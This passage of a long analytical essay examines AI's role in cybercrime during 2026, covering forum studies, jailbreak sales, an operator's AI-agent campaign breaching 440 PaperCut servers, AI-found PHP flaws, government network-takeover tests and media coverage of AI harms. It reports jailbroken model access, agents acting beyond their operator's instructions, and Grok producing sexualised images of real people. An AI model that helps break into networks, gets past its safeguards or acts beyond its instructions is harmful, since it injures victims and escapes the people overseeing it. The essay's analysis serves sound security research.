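This complicates the 2018 argument that cheaper labour would bring many more attacks. Suppose 100 fraudsters share 1,000 gullible victims, ten each. If AI lets every fraudster send ten times as many messages, there are still only 1,000 victims, and each fraudster still gets about ten. Sending more messages increases the total harm only if they reach people whom nobody was reaching before, or fool people who used to be too careful. That may well be happening in some kinds of fraud. The forums revealed little about deepfake fraud against companies, which Hughes and colleagues suspect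 is the work of more professional groups.

The researchers also concluded, partly from members' complaints about short-lived jailbreaks, that the safeguards on mainstream models work better than people assume. In 2023 one seller charged a dollar for a fake nude image, which suggests that customers couldn't easily make their own. The researchers propose tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards hold. By that measure, safeguards failed badly in early 2026, when the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people for anyone who asked.

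This is good evidence that safeguards slow offenders down and cost them money. It's weaker evidence that safeguards prevent crime, because an offender can switch to another model. Many forum members reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had lighter restrictions than American ones.

### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, of which they read 575. Many members began using Claude for coding from January, at about the same time as ordinary programmers. Beginners still struggled. Others finished programs with AI's help but couldn't sell them, presumably because everyone else could now write them too. Some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. Scams offering fake access to Claude became more common.

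The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, so the sample leans towards coding, a bias the researchers had warned about. The move to Claude is still believable, because a simple count of threads that mention it also rose sharply in early 2026.

The first search found about 2,600 threads a month, and the extension added 77,395 in seven months, or about 11,000 a month. Unless the collection changed, forum members were mentioning AI-related words roughly four times as often.

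The researchers summed up their advice to industry, governments and police as "don't panic". They want companies to keep improving safeguards, and they consider AI-made harassment, especially of women, more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They also worry that programmers who lose their jobs to AI may drift into crime.

The study by Hughes and colleagues measures adoption of AI, not losses, and only among people who talk on forums that anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups, larger gangs and governments. People who find a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that success on these forums normally creates a market in tools and guides, and that they found hardly any such market for AI-assisted hacking. That argument is reasonable for people who make money by selling to other criminals, but weaker for someone who works alone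 and has nothing to sell.

### Business models and job worries

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, made a second sceptical argument in *Beyond the Hype*, published on 27 August 2026. They argue that criminals innovate when they have to, usually because they have lost an old source of income. A gang whose phishing emails still work will keep sending them.

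Ransomware is their main example. Much of the technology had been around in banking malware for nearly a decade before ransomware took off in the late 2010s, when gangs changed their business model. They began to attack organisations, which could pay more than individuals. They tailored their demands to each victim, divided the work among specialists and collected payment in cryptocurrency. They also built brands, since a victim who pays has to trust the gang to keep its word.

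Lyne and MacColl doubt that a surge in newly discovered flaws would lead to many more ransomware victims, because gangs already have more potential victims than they can use. When the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and took data relating to over a thousand victims at once, it appeared to struggle to deal with them all.

Suppose a gang can break into 200 companies a month but has only enough people to negotiate with 20. An AI that doubled the break-ins would earn the gang nothing extra, but one that let the same people handle 40 negotiations could double its income. In the extortion case that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude did some of the work that follows a break-in, studying victims' finances and writing the ransom notes. The argument from business models is therefore a strong reason to doubt a "vulnpocalypse" but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will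 help criminals in other ways. RUSI does expect criminals to adopt AI agents widely if their existing methods become much less profitable.

Forum members were divided about AI. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes a review of forums, marketplaces and messaging apps by the security company Sophos. Talk about AI seemed to jump after the Mythos announcement, which suggests that criminals follow the same news as everyone else. Many were cynical and thought that company executives were overreacting. Others feared that AI would take work away from people who write malware by hand, and one complained that the products would get worse. Sophos added that the loudest enthusiasts and critics dominated these discussions, while other criminals might be testing the technology quietly.

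In the same month, Muncaster (2026) reported a much more alarming number in *Infosecurity Europe*. The security company Halcyon had counted 38 underground posts about AI crime tools in December and 1,486 in February, an increase of over 3,800 per cent. The posts were largely offers, mostly of stolen or jailbroken access to ordinary AI services, at prices starting from ten cents. As with the earlier criminal chatbots, a count of offers doesn't show that anyone bought the products or that they worked. Starting from only 38 posts also makes the percentage increase look larger. Halcyon's count fits the other forum studies fairly well if it reflects sellers following a trend.

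### One operator and 440 servers

The first reports of criminals handing whole campaigns to AI agents came out that summer. On 30 July Unit 42 described an agent that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent the agent one instruction over Telegram, and when the agent made no progress against one product, it chose another without being told to. The researchers learned of the operation because the agent accidentally exposed its files to the internet. This was good evidence that criminals were adopting AI agents, but the agent's attempts to break in were not by themselves evidence of damage.

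PaperCut is a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August, the day Lyne and MacColl's article came out, its maker issued emergency fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, SC Media reports. *Agents Gone Wild*, published on 9 September by the security company GreyNoise, describes what followed. On 31 August an operator, probably a Russian speaker, began to prepare an attack with AI, and had a first real victim less than four hours later. The operator then used hundreds of AI agents, which broke into 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one point they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

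| How far the agents got | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

Almost half the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, probably because they make up much of PaperCut's market. The operator's motive is unknown, and GreyNoise gives no figure for financial losses. A school whose passwords were stolen has still suffered harm, since it has to find out what the intruder took and change every stolen password. But a headline about 440 servers could easily make readers think the agents captured 440 networks, when they fully captured only 12.

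Outsiders could check this story much better than they could check Anthropic's two cases from 2025. GreyNoise published technical traces that other organisations could search for. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same campaign, using files that a second security company had recovered. The earliest activity in those files also dates from 31 August. Both companies sell protection, but they had separate evidence.

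It's harder to say how much AI added to the damage. Other attackers were exploiting the flaws before this operator started, and Cl0p had reached more victims through MOVEit in 2023, before such agents existed. The operator was evidently experienced. GreyNoise had seen attacks from the same internet address since early July, and the operator had a list of countries to avoid left over from earlier campaigns. AI probably sped up the work and let one person do what would otherwise have taken several people or several days.

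The operator didn't fully control the agents either. The list of places to avoid included Russia, most of the other former Soviet republics, China, Brazil and South Africa. But GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 servers in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa.

### Whom the sceptics were describing

In the forum study, which ended seven weeks before the PaperCut campaign, Hughes and colleagues found some talk of AI agents, mostly for dull administrative jobs and running fake accounts. By September this was out of date for skilled operators. It could still be accurate for the forums, because one experienced attacker's campaign is no evidence of what thousands of people who sell e-books and junk websites are doing. The campaign also supports the study's main finding, that AI helps people who already have the skills.

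Their argument from silence is weaker. They expected any real advance in AI-assisted hacking to show up as a trade in tools and guides. But GreyNoise discovered the PaperCut operator through decoy systems it runs to attract attackers, and Blackpoint Cyber worked from files in a directory the operator had left open. Carelessness also exposed the July campaign. If investigators mostly find careless operators, the known cases are a minimum, and the forums are a poor place to look for the rest.

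Lyne and MacColl had predicted that criminals wouldn't adopt agents *widely* while older methods were still profitable. Two operators using agents don't refute that. The gap between 440 break-ins and 12 captured networks also fits their view that breaking in is the easy part. Their prediction would be in doubt if the PaperCut operator had extorted money from hundreds of organisations at once, but nobody has reported that.

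The sceptics were therefore mostly right about the people they had studied. But "don't panic" would be the wrong advice for a university network manager, who has to worry about the most capable attacker rather than the average one.

### The PHP emergency

In October researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that is more widely used than PaperCut and runs a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found one of them with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers and several companies.

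Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* said in its headline that the flaws could affect 70 per cent of websites. That figure counts all exposed websites, including any that installed the fix in time and lost nothing. The headline also credited the model with helping to find both flaws, whereas EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) credited it with only one, as OpenAI had.

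*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the disclosure went wrong. The maintainers had announced that a critical repair would come out on 21 October so that website owners could prepare, but Dan Lorenc, whose company had early access, released repaired versions more than six hours early. Some sites shut down to wait for the official repair. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline after attacks began. The Archive's staff used Claude to write repairs for the older versions of PHP it was running, and had the site back within a day.

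Lorenc's account is a clear example of an attention hazard. He says his company first heard only that something was coming up in PHP, and found the flaw that same night by giving a leading model a very basic request. An expert with the same hint would once have faced weeks of searching, but now the hint was almost as useful as the answer, at least to a company with the right tools. The public notice gave attackers the same hint. The maintainers had little choice, since the owners of millions of websites can't prepare for something they haven't heard about, but such advance warnings have become more dangerous.

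Mowshowitz cites an Amazon report that attackers were already exploiting a flaw by 17 October, four days before the planned release. This is evidence of actual attacks, but it doesn't establish how many succeeded or whether the attackers used AI. The PHP case is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do when researchers use it, but it isn't evidence that criminals have adopted it.

Hughes and colleagues found nobody on the forums who had credibly discovered a vulnerability with AI, but professionals were doing so regularly that same year. One of the PHP flaws had reportedly been in the code for 14 years, and people had known about it since 2024 but hadn't thought it serious. An attacker with a good model could search old, neglected reports in the same way.

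Joshua Achiam, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the episode felt like 1 March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns. He wondered whether "internet lockdowns" might follow in a couple of months, which would be around the end of 2026. Mowshowitz was calmer, advising readers to improve their own security and make basic preparations, but not to panic or cancel travel plans.

### The institute's hardest network

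On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published a result that goes well beyond anything criminals are known to have done. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview completed in April. The institute had deliberately given the April network a route for attackers to follow, but it gave Zero Energy none, so the models had to find weaknesses its staff hadn't planned.

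According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had helped find a critical flaw in PHP. Finding a flaw in a program is evidently a different skill from getting all the way through a defended network, and a model with only the first skill can still be useful to an attacker.

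The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. That is a small sample, but a model with a 78 per cent success rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate on this network is very probably higher than 78 per cent. The calculation doesn't apply to other networks.

The test also made things easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that OpenAI's safeguards were off, and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Someone using the public version against a real company would face the obstacles the institute removed. The institute itself makes the point about safeguards.

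Hughes and colleagues had argued that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will do, because criminals lack the money and expertise a laboratory has and have cheaper methods anyway. That is still a good reason not to read the December result as evidence of adoption, but the point about money and expertise is now weaker. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, and the model supplied most of the expertise. For this kind of attack, the main obstacles to criminals are now the safeguards and the defenders.

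Safeguards on one model don't stop criminals from using another. Both of the summer's campaigns relied on DeepSeek models, so the operators didn't need to bypass the safeguards on the best American models. If a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra becomes available without effective restrictions, the institute's test will be a much better guide to real attacks than it was in December.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience at once (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is compatible with the Cambridge advice not to panic, which concerned what ordinary cybercriminals were doing up to July. The centre was talking about an ability that a few models had shown by December and that organisations would need months to prepare for. In August the PaperCut operator had begun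 work four days after the fixes came out, using much weaker models.

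## Attention, money and losses by the end of 2026

One way to test whether news coverage distorts priorities is to rank the same harms by the attention they get, by the money and rules devoted to them, and by the losses they cause. If coverage is diverting money from the worst harms, the first two rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the third. By December 2026, researchers had measured attention in some detail, and police and charities had counted some of the losses, but figures for money were much scarcer.

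### Which risks make the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares English-language news about AI risks in six countries. The researchers searched an index of online news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "deepfake". They could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they wanted, because the rest had disappeared or sat behind paywalls and sign-up pages. GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the harmful effects and sorted them into seven categories. This left 12,385 articles describing 36,793 harms. GPT-4o's sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a random sample of 300.

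| Kind of risk | All articles | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality and environment | 36% | Israel, 25% | South Africa, 45% |
| Malicious use | 33% | United States, 31% | Australia, 39% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | India, 16% | Israel, 26% |
| Unsafe or failing AI systems | 19% | Australia, 14% | Israel, 21% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Israel, 15% | Australia, 22% |
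| Privacy and security | 15% | United States, 14% | Israel, 19% |
| Relying too much on AI | 9% | Israel, 6% | Britain, 11% |

An article can count in several rows. Malicious use came first in Britain, India, Australia and Israel, and second in the United States and South Africa. American outlets supplied nearly two thirds of the articles, so the overall column mostly reflects them. South Africa's 206 articles came from three outlets, and one newspaper published 148 of them, so the country's figures may reflect that newspaper more than South African coverage as a whole.

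*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential threats made up only about 9 per cent of the news coverage it studied, even in Europe and the Middle East, the regions that stressed them most. This gives little support to critics who worry that talk of extinction fills the news.

Malicious use appeared in 43 per cent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 36 per cent of those from left-wing ones. The examples that Allaham and colleagues give from right-wing outlets include the government misusing AI to make it "woke", while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right propaganda. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that right-wing readers were hearing more about hackers and fraudsters. Hardly any left-wing articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

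The category also combines hacking, weapons, fraud and fake sexual images, so it can't show which of these gets the most coverage. Every article in the sample is about AI, so the study can't compare coverage of AI fraud with coverage of fraud that doesn't involve AI.

### How an attack becomes a story

Much of what the public knows about cyberattacks starts with the free reports that security companies publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that these reports are mainly advertisements. A company can't easily prove that its product works, so it demonstrates its skill by analyzing a clever attack on an important victim. It has little reason to write about attacks on activists, journalists and charities, because these groups can't afford the product.

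The three researchers collected 629 company reports from 2009 to 2018. Only 82, or 13 per cent, discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 made one their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware of the kind investigators found on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who was working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi shortly before Khashoggi's murder.

A low share doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit such people. Better evidence comes from one hacking group, APT28, which American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. One security company found that 36 per cent of the group's targets in a 2016 phishing campaign were activists, journalists and the like, second only to military targets at 41 per cent. In another campaign the figure was 21 per cent. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society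 at all, and two concentrated on it. Deibert has a stake in the argument because he runs Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates attacks on civil society. He and his co-authors acknowledge that independent groups like his have the opposite bias.

Journalists then choose which of the attacks in company reports to cover. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets describe a statistical study they did with Christos Makridis on what makes coverage more likely. Attacks that used a zero-day, a flaw the software's developer doesn't yet know about, got significantly more stories. Attacks on armed forces and financial firms got fewer, which the researchers hadn't expected. Disruptive attacks seemed to get more coverage than spying, but that difference could have been due to chance.

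They found no significant sign that the press favoured attacks by Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The company reports do lean that way. When they named a government behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. So this slant seems to enter before reporters see the story, and a journalist who covered the company reports fairly would still reproduce it. The preference for zero-days over stolen passwords helps explain why Claude Mythos, which found thousands of zero-days, was such a big story.

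European coverage also favours visible attacks. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* compares a database of politically relevant cyber incidents with what selected European outlets report. Since January 2023 the outlets had covered 6 per cent of the incidents. Attacks that deface a website or knock it offline with a flood of traffic made up 30 per cent of the incidents they covered, but 15 per cent of those in the database. Such attacks are easy to notice, while a data theft may take months to discover. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023) warned that this mismatch could misdirect public spending on security. The warning is plausible, but the mismatch does not show that any spending changed.

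### Counting harm from newspapers

The best-known counts of harm from AI also come from news articles. The AI Incident Database, which contributors and editors compile mostly from press reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of a widely read annual survey, included the rise in its first finding. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving malicious use had increased eightfold since 2022. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the overall growth partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

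Reporters write more about a harm that alarms people, so the database gains more entries for it, and officials who consult the database see a harm that appears to be spreading. They may then announce a response, which reporters also cover. Two equally common harms could have very different numbers of entries in the database if only one makes good stories.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of AI incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more harmful. They tried to separate these causes for chatbots that encourage suicidal users or fail to discourage them. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses software to gather news stories, appeared to contain eight matching American incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates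 and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the real numbers, mostly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

| American conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
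| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The raw count had grown almost tenfold, while the total harm had less than doubled and the risk in each conversation had probably fallen. These estimates are rough and assume that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, but they are still more informative than the 77 entries. Allowing for the uncertainty, the team gave only a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell.

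Mengesha and colleagues couldn't use their method to classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, the harms that cause the most alarm, because attackers don't disclose what they attempt and nobody reports the attempts that fail. Public data therefore can't establish whether AI is making each attempted attack or scam more dangerous.

News-based counts can also be too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, suggests that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of extra attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. The counts also depend on the habits of a few people. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors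 sent in 84 per cent of all submissions. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific contributor said they stopped searching for articles about an incident when nothing new turned up or time ran out.

News reaches the people who assess risks. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, who described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Some compliance teams in financial firms depended on news links that colleagues shared. Coverage could therefore influence priorities, but this doesn't show that any employer changed its spending as a result.

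### What the losses look like

Victims report directly to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so its figures don't depend on what journalists find interesting. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), that year's report was the first to include a section on AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those were about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. The average loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

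SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor because many victims can't tell that a criminal used AI. That is a good reason to think AI was involved in more fraud than the FBI recorded, but it doesn't show that AI caused at least $893 million in damage. PPC Land describes the figure as covering schemes "referencing AI", and a victim who mentions a cloned voice may be mistaken. Even if every victim was right, some of the losses might have happened without AI.

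The largest losses came from older kinds of crime. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments, $3 billion to fraudulent business emails and $2.1 billion to bogus technical support. Adding romance fraud and impersonation of government officials brings the sum to $15.4 billion, about three quarters of the total. All five rely mainly on persuading someone to hand over money. Ransomware, which gets far more attention from the security press, wasn't among the FBI's ten costliest crime types, though companies often have reasons not to tell the police they paid.

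Verizon's yearly study of how intruders get into organisations found that software flaws were the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches and overtaking stolen passwords (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The study covered November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so the change came before anyone had access to Mythos.

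Verizon's figure of 31 per cent covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* wrongly said in its headline that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31 per cent of breaches. Three days after Verizon's announcement, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's official computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the mistake in its headline. Verizon's press release had encouraged the confusion by placing the figure "in an AI world".

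Sexual images have to be counted differently because the harm isn't mainly financial. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The headline understates the growth because it compares six months with twelve; the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high. The number of videos had grown even faster a year earlier, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*.

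AI-generated material was still a tiny part of the charity's caseload. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number of reports containing realistic AI material in 2025 at 491. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images that year, so about one in 640 contained such material. One report can contain many images, and the charity can only count what its analysts find.

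### The rankings side by side

| Harm | News coverage | Money and rules | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet crime with no mention of AI | No good figure | No good figure | $20 billion (US, 2025) |
| Crime that victims linked to AI | Part of the 33% for all malicious use; no separate figure | US ruling on cloned voices in calls (2024); no good figure for money | $893 million (US, 2025) |
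| AI-assisted hacking | Part of the same 33%; no separate figure | From Anthropic alone, up to $100 million in credits and $39 million for open-source security; no good total | No good figure |
| AI-made sexual images of children | Part of the same 33%; no separate figure | US Take It Down Act (2025); no good figure for money | 6,310 images found in half a year; no good measure of the harm |
| Hacking of activists and journalists | 13% of security companies' reports, 2009–2018; no good figure for news | No good figure | No good figure |

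The table has too many empty cells to rank the harms properly. The money column is the hardest to fill because organisations budget for staff and software rather than for harms. For example, a security team that installs patches and trains staff to question payment requests is addressing several harms at once.

The size of a loss doesn't settle where money should go. AI-assisted hacking may have drawn a lot of money without a proven loss, while ordinary fraud takes $20 billion a year, but a small loss can also mean that the money was well spent, as in the argument over the year 2000 bug. As in the invented security budget of the first section, the next dollar should go wherever it prevents the most harm. The case for spending in advance is also stronger for hacking than for most crimes, given what the newest models did to the British institute's test network in December. Ranking harms in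 dollars would put sexual images of children last, which hardly anyone would accept.

The table shows that lawmakers wrote a criminal law against fake sexual images, so the alarm over hacking didn't keep that harm off the agenda altogether. Attacks on activists and journalists look more neglected. The table has no figure for money or losses in their case, and the companies best placed to supply one have little commercial reason to do so.

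### Has one harm crowded out another?

Hughes and colleagues, who studied the criminal forums, think that AI-made harassment, particularly of women, deserves more urgent attention than AI's effect on ordinary cybercrime. Some evidence supports this. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, though some may not have involved AI. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 75,000 complaints in 2025 of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim, but that figure doesn't separate out cases involving AI.

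These numbers support giving harassment a higher priority, but they don't show that hacking took anything away from it. When the chatbot Grok began sexualising photographs of real people in late December 2025, the uproar led to quick action. By 19 January, Booth reports, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, and Grok's maker had restricted its image tools. Only two months earlier, Anthropic's account of Chinese spies using Claude had been widely covered in the technology news. There was evidently enough public attention for both, at least in bursts. The most damaging shortage would be of police and charity staff to help victims afterwards, and experiments on public worry, like Hoes and Gilardi's, can't show whether there was one.

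Alarm can also increase total funding. Anthropic's credits and grants for Glasswing were new money for many volunteer maintainers of open-source software, and nobody had to cut a fraud budget to provide them. Earlier alarms had less encouraging results. Much of the money for the year 2000 bug came out of existing computing budgets, so other projects presumably had to wait, and Leitenberg thought the biodefence boom after 2001 prepared mostly for the wrong threat.

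The best argument for the recent alarm is that fear of Mythos may have persuaded companies to patch faster, which helps against attackers with or without AI. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that organisations had patched only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that the median time to finish patching had risen to 43 days. Faster patching would therefore strengthen companies where Verizon's figures show they were weakest. Verizon, which sells security services, also concludes that the fundamentals are still the best defence.

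That argument applies much better to hacking than to the largest losses in the FBI's figures. Patching software won't stop a pensioner from sending savings to a fake investment fund or help a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude. A company that reacts to news of AI hacking by updating its software faster may become much safer from intruders without reducing its risk of paying a forged invoice. Money spent on preventing hacking does the least to reduce fraud and harassment, so crowding out is most likely between hacking and those two.

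There is no direct evidence of cause in either direction. Allaham and colleagues measured articles, Maschmeyer and colleagues measured reports and press stories, and the FBI measured complaints. To show that coverage had affected spending, someone would have to follow the same harms through all three rankings over several years, and compare organisations that saw heavy coverage with similar ones that didn't. A police force could start by checking its own records to see how many investigators it moved from fraud or child abuse to AI-related hacking after April 2026, and what happened to the cases they left behind.
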